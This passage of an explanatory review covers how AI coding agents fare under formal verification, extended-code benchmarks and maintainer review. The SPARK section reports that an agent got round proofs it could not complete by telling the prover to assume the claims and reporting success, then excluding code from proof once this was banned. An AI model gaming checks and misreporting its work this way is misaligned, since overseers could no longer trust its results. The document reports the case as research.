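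The best newer models already pass 95% or more of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a specification, though in a different harness, so they have little room to repeat the gain.

### Why specifications that agents write for themselves don't help

Opus 4.8 had little trouble with the proofs. In a separate experiment, it had to write a specification and code that satisfied it, but did not have to fix the repository. In each of four runs, the Nagini verifier accepted the code for 499 or 500 of the 500 tasks.

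The problem was the specifications, of which auditors approved an average of only 56%. Three model auditors examined each one, with tools to run code through the verifier and call the real functions. They approved 46.0% of the Nagini specifications, 60.0% of the Velvet ones and 61.4% of the Lean ones. The most common defect, at 42.5%, was that the specification covered too little of what the issue asked for. Another 13.1% ruled out correct behaviour. Three other defects were each below 4%: assuming something false, excluding legitimate inputs, and letting wrong code through in the functions the specification did describe.

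The Django patch from the previous section, which changed `escape()` but not `urlize()`, shows how this happens. Even if the specification of `escape()` were accurate and the proof valid, the links would still break. Misreading the requirement has the same effect. An agent that thinks the refund limit applies to each refund separately will write the postcondition *a* ≤ *C*, and the verifier will accept the code that overpays.

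Auditing the specification gives a reviewer some evidence about whether the patch is correct. A stronger model audited the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote with Nagini while producing its patches, without seeing the patches or their test results. Of the patches whose specifications it approved, 2.1% failed the hidden tests, compared with 22.3% of those whose specifications it rejected. This may be partly because difficult tasks lead to both faulty specifications and faulty patches. The stronger model also rejected 58% of the specifications behind patches that passed.

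### Why plain English raised the score and left deviations

The EARS documents, with about 15 numbered criteria per task, produced the highest test score. But the agent had no way to check its code against them, whereas a verifier rejects code until every clause holds for every input. The agent could overlook a criterion, or meet it in the usual case but not for an empty list. The hidden tests would often not catch this, because the median task in SWE-bench Verified has a single test for the requested change. Better instructions were enough to get the tested behaviour right nearly every time, and the audit then examined behaviour that no test covered.

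That explanation is plausible, but the two sets of runs were checked differently. For the EARS runs, the auditor looked for faults in the Python patch itself. For the formal runs, the verifier checked a separate implementation, and three model judges decided whether the patch behaved the same way. Ma and colleagues did not audit the patches from the formal runs. The Nagini specifications describe an average of 1.4 functions per task, so a patch could have a fault outside those functions and still count as a success. The small loss in the formal runs (0.9 points, against 17.8 for EARS) therefore doesn't establish that formal specifications prevent the deviations. Running the same audit on both sets of patches would show whether they do.

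### Does a difference from the reference patch mean an error?

A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct, because an issue often leaves room for other solutions. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared passing patches from three older tools with the reference patches and found that 29.6% behaved differently on some input. The researchers read 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

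One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but under one setting it also rejected some valid ones. The patch fixed this by disabling the check under that setting, so SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates too. In 13 of the 77 cases, the patches differed from the reference because they explicitly handled more situations. That may be an improvement, an unnecessary change or a new bug.

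If those 77 are typical, between 8% and 28% of the passing patches were wrong, depending on how the undecided cases are resolved. According to its appendix, the SWE-Proof audit counts a difference in behaviour as an error only if it also violates the formal specification. However, the agents that wrote those specifications could see the reference patch, so some of the developer's arbitrary choices may have become requirements. The scikit-learn threshold is one example. A computer reruns every counterexample, but a model has to judge whether the task requires the behaviour in question.

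The results on SWE-Bench Pro also suggest caution. There the audit reduced the pass rate from 61.2% to 17.4%, overturning about 72% of the passing patches. Weaker hidden tests could be responsible, as Ma and colleagues believe, but longer patches also have more room to differ legitimately, and the tests that SWE-ABS added lowered agents' scores by only slightly more points on Pro than on Verified. The 31.5% on Verified is best read as a high estimate, and the earlier range of one in twelve to one in five is better supported.

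The proofs have their own limits. In 150 of the 500 tasks, at least one verifier's version depends on an axiom about unchanged code. Across both benchmarks, the researchers tested the axioms against 25.7 million observations of the real functions and found no violation, but testing does not prove them. The proofs also apply to translated code, while the software that runs is Python. To compare the Velvet and Lean versions with the real code, the researchers had to translate them back into Python, a step they call "the weakest link in the guarantee".

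### Cheaper proofs

A team can avoid the translation by writing the program in a language made for verification. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had coding agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language, and prove properties of it. The prover confirmed all 49,280 of the small claims that made up the proofs. For one encryption component, the agents needed roughly six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. From this single comparison, Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in supervision.

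Faults still got through. For most components, including all the network protocols, the proofs ruled out run-time errors such as out-of-bounds access but did not cover what the code was meant to compute. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with another computer also succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

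An agent also cheated when it couldn't prove some claims, telling the prover to assume them and then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, an agent excluded whole sections of code from the proof instead.

Mathematics gives a sense of how much less effort computer-checked proofs now take. In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. According to Anthropic's technical write-up, the only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A program confirmed that this line matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

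A company that wants to check a refund rule has no agreed one-line statement in a library to compare it with. In SWE-Proof, the median fix changes seven lines, and the median file containing its specification and reference implementation is between 100 and 151 lines long. The company also has to trust the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus short proof of that theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

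### Writing specifications from plain language

Much of the newer work on verified code supplies the specification rather than having the AI write it. For example, *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write and prove whole repositories from a given specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also supplies the specification, and trains models on feedback from verifiers, partly with SWE-Proof's tasks.

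Checking a specification against its author's intent is harder than checking code against a specification, because the intent isn't written down in a form that a computer can use. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct formalization as one that allows exactly the behaviour the user intends, and notes that only the user knows what that is. Experts can also misjudge whether a specification matches the intent. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

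One remedy is to translate the specification back into English. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, have one model describe a formal specification without seeing the original request, and a second model compare that description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, and the description showed that the specification removed the last. They tested the method on textbook programs in the verification language Dafny and on competition mathematics in three proof languages. Its average accuracy on faithful and unfaithful specifications was 88–93%, compared with 80–84% for a single model that saw both texts. All 182 defective Dafny examples had passed the verifier. But most of the defects were small, deliberate changes, such as a different number or a weakened condition, so the test is weak evidence that the method would catch the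 main failure in SWE-Proof, in which whole functions are missing.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, address that problem more directly. Their system splits a request into separate requirements, writes tests for each and records which requirement each test belongs to, so that a failed test shows which part of the specification needs repair. Training on 343,000 examples from this process raised models' specification-writing scores by 62–106%. Such training is resource-intensive in Lean because, as *AuXSpec* (2026) explains, checking a specification against even one test case means proving a theorem. *AuXSpec* instead uses postconditions that a computer can run.

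Another option is to ask the user about the edge cases. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. For example, it could ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should include 2 once or twice. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. But TiCoder asks only when the candidates disagree, so if they all apply the refund limit to each refund separately, it never asks the user how to handle a second refund.

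## Experiments in which agents keep extending the same code

The tests and proofs in the last two sections check one change at a time. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, nobody has to build on the agent's patch. This hides problems caused by early design choices, many of which appear only when the requirements change, as with the second rounding routine in the refund example.

Agents score much lower when they have to build on their own earlier code. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 98 tasks from the histories of seven open-source projects, many of which depended on earlier tasks. Models that score over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38.03% on these. The agents kept adding features steadily, but they also broke existing ones, and the faults spread to later work that relied on the broken features.

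Those projects still came with a design that people had chosen. To see the effect of an agent's own design, researchers have to start the agent with no existing code and then keep adding requirements.

### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code. It contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a further specification and the code it has written so far, but no memory of the earlier sessions. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to organise the code, and it never sees the tests.

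In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files and plain text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rework it for the second version and again for the fifth.

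The hidden tests are of four kinds. Core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows, error tests check how the program handles failures, and functionality tests check its behaviour more widely. Regression tests repeat the tests from earlier checkpoints. A checkpoint counts towards the strict score only if every test passes. The isolated score leaves out the regression tests, and the core score uses only the core tests.

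Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself in two ways. Erosion is the extent to which a program's decisions have piled up in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is one more than its number of branches. The `refund` function has a CC of 4, because it branches at an `if`, an `or` and an `except`. Writing SLOC for a function's lines of source code:

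> mass of a function = CC × √SLOC
>
> erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has four functions, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, and a fifth with a CC of 16 and 64 lines. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 64 together, and the large one has a mass of 128. Erosion is 128/192, or 0.67. If somebody splits the large function into five helpers with three branches each, erosion falls to zero, although the program still has the same number of branches.

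Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

> verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

A line that fits both descriptions counts once. The researchers wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, drawing on verbose code they had observed, best practices and complaints on social media.

### Scores as the programs grow

None of the 15 models tested solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score, at 14.8%, or 29 checkpoints. Its isolated score was 28.1%, and its core score was 66.8%.

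Under the strict score, a mistake at the second checkpoint can fail every later one, because the regression tests keep checking for it. This standard suits a payment system, where a new feature must not break refunds. But a single unfair test can also fail the rest of a problem, so strict scores are especially sensitive to the overspecified tests that auditors found in other benchmarks.

Between the first and last checkpoints, the pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5% on core tests, from 80.1% to 62.2% on error-handling tests, and only from 62.7% to 57.7% on tests of wider functionality. Meanwhile, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold.

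Some of this decline would probably have happened even if the existing code had been perfect, because later specifications can be harder. In the search tool, for example, matching code structure is much harder than matching text. Orlanski and colleagues did not run the later checkpoints from a clean starting point, so they can't separate the effect of harder requirements from that of worse code.

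The code measurements are more direct evidence of deterioration. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program went from 3.6 highly complex functions to 23.7. In one program, which managed computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a main function that had 38 lines and a CC of 13 and used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a CC of 92. The agent had replaced the standard tool with a hand-written loop that handled seven options separately, each with the same pair of branches.

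Newer models have barely raised the strict score. The table gives each model's highest-ranked run on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in November 2026, followed by the averages for the paper's agents and for human projects.

| Model or group | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
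| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Agents in the paper, average | | | | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 473 human repositories, average | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three checkpoints out of 196. Core scores have improved somewhat more. Older figures for the benchmark are not comparable because an earlier version, which Orlanski describes in *agent copy pasta*, had only 20 problems and 93 checkpoints.

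### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with human code from 473 open-source Python projects, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks, and measured up to 30 versions from each project's history. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the current versions of these projects. Its erosion also increased faster, by 0.0264 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.0053 between sampled versions of the human projects.

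The comparison has several weaknesses. No human programmer attempted the 36 problems. The agents wrote small programs from scratch and were told to satisfy the specification and do nothing else, while most of the human projects had years of maintenance behind them. An agent's checkpoint also represents a different amount of work from the step between two sampled versions of a human project. The rules for identifying wasteful code came partly from watching agents, so they may miss the ways people waste lines.

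A high verbosity score isn't always a sign of carelessness. The popular machine-learning library Transformers scores 0.451, about the same as the average agent, mostly because it has a separate implementation for each family of models.

GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the human average, so the 2.3-fold gap may no longer hold for the newest models. But the leaderboard doesn't show which prompt each run used, and some of its older rows match runs in which the researchers asked for cleaner code. Astra's erosion is still well above the human average.

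### What quality prompts change

Orlanski and colleagues tested two prompts that ask for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, deep nesting and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy up. In their abstract, the researchers put the reduction in initial erosion and verbosity at up to a third. Their results table, which averages over all checkpoints, has a larger effect on erosion. These are the figures for the default prompt and the anti-slop prompt:

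| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by about 34–57% and verbosity by about 27–34%. The plan-first prompt had a smaller effect on both. Neither prompt generally stopped the code from getting worse at later checkpoints, although GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was an exception.

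Strict scores fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and costs rose by 12.1%. The drop in correctness is uncertain, because there was only one run per model and prompt, and a single early mistake can cause failures at several checkpoints. Still, both prompts include an instruction to minimise "extra defensive checks or try/catch blocks that are abnormal". An agent following it could leave out a check that a company needs in a refund function.

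Repeating the request seems to work better than making it once per checkpoint. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four smaller models on 35 of the same problems. The harness sent the agent a message after every turn in which it changed code. A general reminder to keep the code simple and well tested lowered erosion by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. When the message also listed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint.

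Much of that improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with a single caller were still part of that caller, only 8–18% of the reduction remained for three of the four models. The agents did simplify the code somewhat, since total branches in those three models' programs fell by 14–21%. But if a team sets a complexity target, agents will probably meet it largely by moving code between functions.

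### Whether agents reuse existing code

Erosion and verbosity describe what the code looks like, but not whether the agent could have used existing code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called RepoReuse, which has 75 chains of five tasks, or turns, set in five established Python libraries. At each turn, the agent adds a file with three new functions. These files stay in the project, so the agent can use them in later turns.

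Each turn has a reference solution that calls functions already in the library and, from the second turn, functions that the agent wrote earlier. These are the reuse targets. The researchers calculated three measures:

- Reuse is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls directly.
- Recall is the share of targets whose source code the agent read during that turn. One line is enough.
- The duplicated-chain rate is the share of chains in which the agent has reimplemented at least one target so far. A target counts as reimplemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls, leaving out Python's built-in ones. Targets that call fewer than three such functions don't count.

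The last measure is only a rough guide to duplication. It would miss a duplicate of a short routine like `round_cents`, which calls too few functions to qualify. It could also flag two functions that use the same helpers for different purposes.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each in two harnesses, which makes 3,000 turns in all. None of these is among the strongest current models. Averaged over the eight combinations, the results were:

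| Measure | Start | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of library code | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Reuse of library code | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Reuse of the agent's own earlier code | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents' reuse of library code hardly changed, even though they read less. By turn 5, they were calling many library functions without opening them, possibly because their own earlier files already contained examples of those calls.

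The more puzzling result is that the agents' reuse of their own code fell by about 15 points, even though the task description listed the earlier functions and encouraged their use. The agents also read at least part of nearly every earlier function they could have used (98.9% or more in every combination). In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres numbers within groups, then read that function on the next turn and wrote the same logic again. Its new file passed all ten tests but was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution, which called the existing function.

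The share of duplicated chains can never fall, because a chain counts as duplicated from its first duplicate onward. If every turn carried the same 13.8% risk, the expected share after five turns would be 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52%, close to the observed 50.8%. Duplicates accumulated, but this measure alone gives no evidence that agents became more likely to create them.

The models also differ in ways the average doesn't show. The same calculation predicts 55% for GPT-5.6 Terra in the simpler harness and 39% for DeepSeek in the other, but the actual figures were 60% and 25%.

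In an experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, giving the agent a short list of its earlier functions, with their names, inputs and behaviour, raised reuse of its own code from 30.0% to 67.8%. Giving it the functions' complete source code instead left reuse at 29.2%. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the list came with an encouragement to reuse the functions. With the list, the agent also read less of the library and reused less of it (50.5% of targets, down from 58.9%).

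The tasks are quite artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each one by picking functions for the solution to use and then inventing a request that called for them. A programmer might sensibly solve some of the tasks without those functions. Ma, Wang and colleagues also deleted the libraries' tests and version histories, which a working programmer would consult, and told agents not to modify existing files, so an agent couldn't adapt an old function that nearly fitted. The results are good evidence that agents often rewrite code they have just read, but the percentages may differ in a company's own codebase.

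### Whether untidy code makes later changes fail

Untidy code matters for reliability if it leads to faults. In SlopCodeBench, the correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was close to zero (−0.018). Program length was a better predictor, at −0.212. Consistent with this, complexity reports in the feedback experiment removed nearly all the erosion without a detectable gain in correctness. Chapados and colleagues suspect that the benefit would appear in much larger programs, which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

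In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), who work for SonarSource, a company that sells tools for checking code quality, made a more controlled comparison. They prepared six pairs of projects that behaved the same but differed in how clean the code was, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times on each version. For tasks of this size, the pass rate did not differ, but in the cleaner versions the agent used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

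Code that was already wrong did cause later failures. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 series of three changes from 50 Python projects. They ran the second and third changes in each series twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. Both runs have the same task but different starting code, a comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks.

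Over 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. Two thirds of the starting points written by agents already failed hidden tests from an earlier change. When the agents' code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already solved, they did about as well as from the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

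One of the failures shows a drawback of reusing code. An agent working on a library that reads file differences wrote faulty logic for splitting input into lines. It reused that logic on the next task and failed, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' version. It might have succeeded if it had ignored its own earlier code. Similarly, a new "refund the whole order" feature that calls the faulty `refund` function would also overpay.

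These results don't show whether duplicated logic is dangerous, because the experiments rarely require a change to a rule that the code applies in two places. Of the 200 later changes that Pan and colleagues studied, 106 extended earlier behaviour and only 14 modified it. RepoReuse includes no such changes because its agents can't edit existing files.

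## What maintainers reject in code that passes its tests

Hidden tests check what a change does in the cases somebody thought to test, but not whether it belongs in the project or whether the next programmer will be able to work with it. In open-source software, maintainers make those judgements when they decide which pull requests to merge. Findings about their decisions seem to conflict. When researchers asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests, they rejected more than half. But when maintainers reject AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, they seldom give faulty code as the reason.

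### METR's blind review

In a study by METR (2026), four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one on pytest (a testing tool).

METR uploaded each change as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers either accepted it or asked for changes, gave a main reason for each rejection, and estimated how close the code was to being ready to merge. Nobody told them where a change came from. They saw the same issue several times with different patches, but a check found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

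The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years ago, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated these changes 90% ready on average, so many of the rejections were probably for minor problems.

METR therefore reports each model's merge rate as a percentage of the human rate, which is 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its normalized score is 34/68, or 50%. To see why this might be fair, suppose 50 of a model's 100 patches deserve merging, but maintainers reject 32% of those as a matter of taste. They accept 34, and dividing by 0.68 gives the original 50. The calculation assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and are equally strict with good patches from people and from models.

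On average, the normalized merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the normalized test score. The raw gap was 34.9 points. Human patches all pass the tests, so normalizing changes only the merge rate, and the averages behind the two gaps follow from a pair of equations:

> test score − merge rate = 34.9
>
> test score − merge rate / 0.68 = 24.2

About 58% of the AI-written patches passed the tests, but maintainers accepted only about 23%, or 33% after normalization. They accepted roughly two in five of the AI patches that passed, compared with two in three of the human-written patches. According to METR, roughly half of the passing AI patches were unfit to merge, even after normalization.

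The human rate of 68% comes from only 47 patches, and the published error margins don't include the resulting uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. That would put the normalized gap between roughly 15 and 29 points, so there is little doubt that a gap exists.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't do what was required, broke other code, or was poorly written (e.g. verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards). The mix of reasons varied by model. The two middle columns below give the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time.

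| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers | How its failures compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Most patches failed the tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more passed, but maintainers found more that didn't work |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Fewer failed the tests, more fell short only on quality |
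| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker on quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mainly better quality than Opus 4 |

The task lengths are rough, because most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time and the estimates rely on extrapolation.

Maintainers rarely rejected patches mainly for damaging other code, as Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul observed in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). Ritter also attributed the quality rejections largely to maintainers' personal opinions. This is partly true, but maintainers apply their opinions to human code too, and the normalization is meant to account for that. Personal opinion also can't explain the rejection of patches that didn't fix the issue. Those were false passes of the kind that weak test suites let through, and maintainers found them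 by reading the code.

The reasons for rejection matter more than the total to someone who has to vouch for a refund system, because a clumsily written patch may still pay every refund correctly. Only rejections for code that doesn't work or that damages other code are direct evidence of unreliability, so the 24-point gap can't be used as an error rate.

### How far the result reaches

Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

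The review conditions were also artificial. The maintainers couldn't use continuous integration (CI), the automated tests and style checks that usually run on a pull request. They knew that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them less suspicious. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, and it removed stray debugging files, which both helped the agents. But the human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have recognised some of them.

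METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue. That is surprisingly few, given that Aggarwal and Hu later flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks as having overly strict tests. The 31 patches weren't a random sample, and a maintainer can reject a working patch for its style. If the tests discarded more good patches than the check found, the true gap is narrower, but the low acceptance rate among patches that passed would stay the same.

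The gap also varied between projects. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the project's standards can't be separated from the reviewer's.

The evidence on trends is weak, partly because it covers only five models. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn merge rates rose faster than test scores. The blog Entropic Thoughts refitted the merge rates, found that a flat line predicted the later ones better than a rising one, and concluded that models hadn't become better programmers for over a year. A commenter in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the data stop just before Claude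 Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many users noticed a jump in quality.

### Newer models

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is the closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it. A patch that misses a blocking condition scores zero, and any other patch earns credit for the quality conditions it meets. Tests and language models check the conditions, so no maintainer reads the submitted patches.

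In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but the patch scores zero because somebody may later change where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, and only the first line would then go to the new destination. Having two rounding routines creates the same risk, and no test of the program's current behaviour could reveal it.

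Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter conditions. Some conditions require an agent to work out what the request leaves unstated, such as fixing a bug in a second place when the request mentions only one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. This score averages partial credit on deliberately hard tasks, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the model's ordinary work. Still, it makes it unlikely that the problem is confined to the models METR tested.

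Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal library, has also noticed improvement. He estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests the library receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he describes AI-written fixes going from plainly wrong to roughly right over about a year, though this is his impression of a single project.

### Rejected pull requests on GitHub

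Three teams have gone through rejected agent pull requests by hand and recorded a reason for each. All three used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub in 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still accessible. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covered 306 rejected bug fixes. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared 545 rejected pull requests from agents with 109 from people. The table leaves out the less common reasons.

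| Sample | No review or no clear reason | Inactive, duplicate or superseded | Failed automated checks | Wrong or incomplete code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues, 600 from agents | 38.0% | 23.7% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues, 306 bug fixes from agents | 49.3% | 23.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, 545 from agents | 69.0% | 16.7% | no such category | 1.1% |
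| Nakashima and colleagues, 109 from people | 62.4% | 18.4% | no such category | 0.9% |

Some of these labels are uncertain. The two people who labelled the 306 bug fixes disagreed on 93 of them, and a third person had to help resolve the disagreements.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), by Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, reports a much higher figure, attributing 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent. But it counted failed checks as well as code that reviewers found faulty, and it excluded pull requests on which no human had commented. If we treat the 600 cases the same way, dropping the 228 that nobody really reviewed and adding failed checks to the faulty code, we get 133 out of 334, or about 40%, so the studies' results are closer than their headline figures.

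### Why the two kinds of study disagree

METR paid maintainers to judge every patch. On GitHub, a pull request can lapse without anyone reading it, which leaves no verdict on its code.

Recorded rejection reasons can understate how often code is wrong when each pull request gets only one reason and other reasons come first. In an invented example, 40 of 100 rejected pull requests contain a serious fault. Maintainers close 60 of the 100 unread, including 24 of the faulty ones. Of the 16 faulty ones that remain, they close eight as duplicates or because a check failed, before anyone reviews the logic. A researcher who counts the recorded reasons will find wrong code in 8% of the rejected pull requests, although the true share is 40%. The table's figure for human pull requests is just as low, and it is not evidence that 99% of rejected human code is sound.

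The tasks differ too. Every issue in SWE-bench Verified was one the project wanted fixed, so a patch couldn't be unwanted or a duplicate. Agents on GitHub often repeat work that somebody else has already done.

Maintainers may also reject a change because of who or what wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop". Maintainers mostly gave no reason, and the reasons they did give ranged from a failed build to a feeling that the code looked AI-written. The reviewers in METR's study couldn't openly reject a patch for being AI-written, although they could have guessed its origin from the style.

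### Faults that look correct on reading

An expert reviewer can see when a patch solves the wrong problem, ignores a convention or repeats code already in the project. Reading is a less reliable way to find logic errors. For example, a reviewer will notice the overpayment in the `refund` function only if they consider a second refund.

METR's study doesn't measure how often maintainers miss such faults. To measure that, researchers would have to slip in patches that pass the tests but have known faults, and count how many the maintainers accept. There is some evidence that experts miss faults in human-written code. Cognition audited the merged changes behind its tasks, all of which maintainers had approved, and frequently found subtle edge cases that the code handled badly. In one project, an agent discovered a security hole in the approved code.

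Many agent pull requests also get little visible scrutiny. In a sample of 364 merged ones, Peralta and colleagues found no sign of requested revisions or reviewers' corrections in 79.1%. The same was true of 165 of the 167 from OpenAI Codex. Some developers may have reviewed the work before opening the pull request. A review in a conversation with the agent leaves no comments on GitHub, as Baltes (2026) points out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

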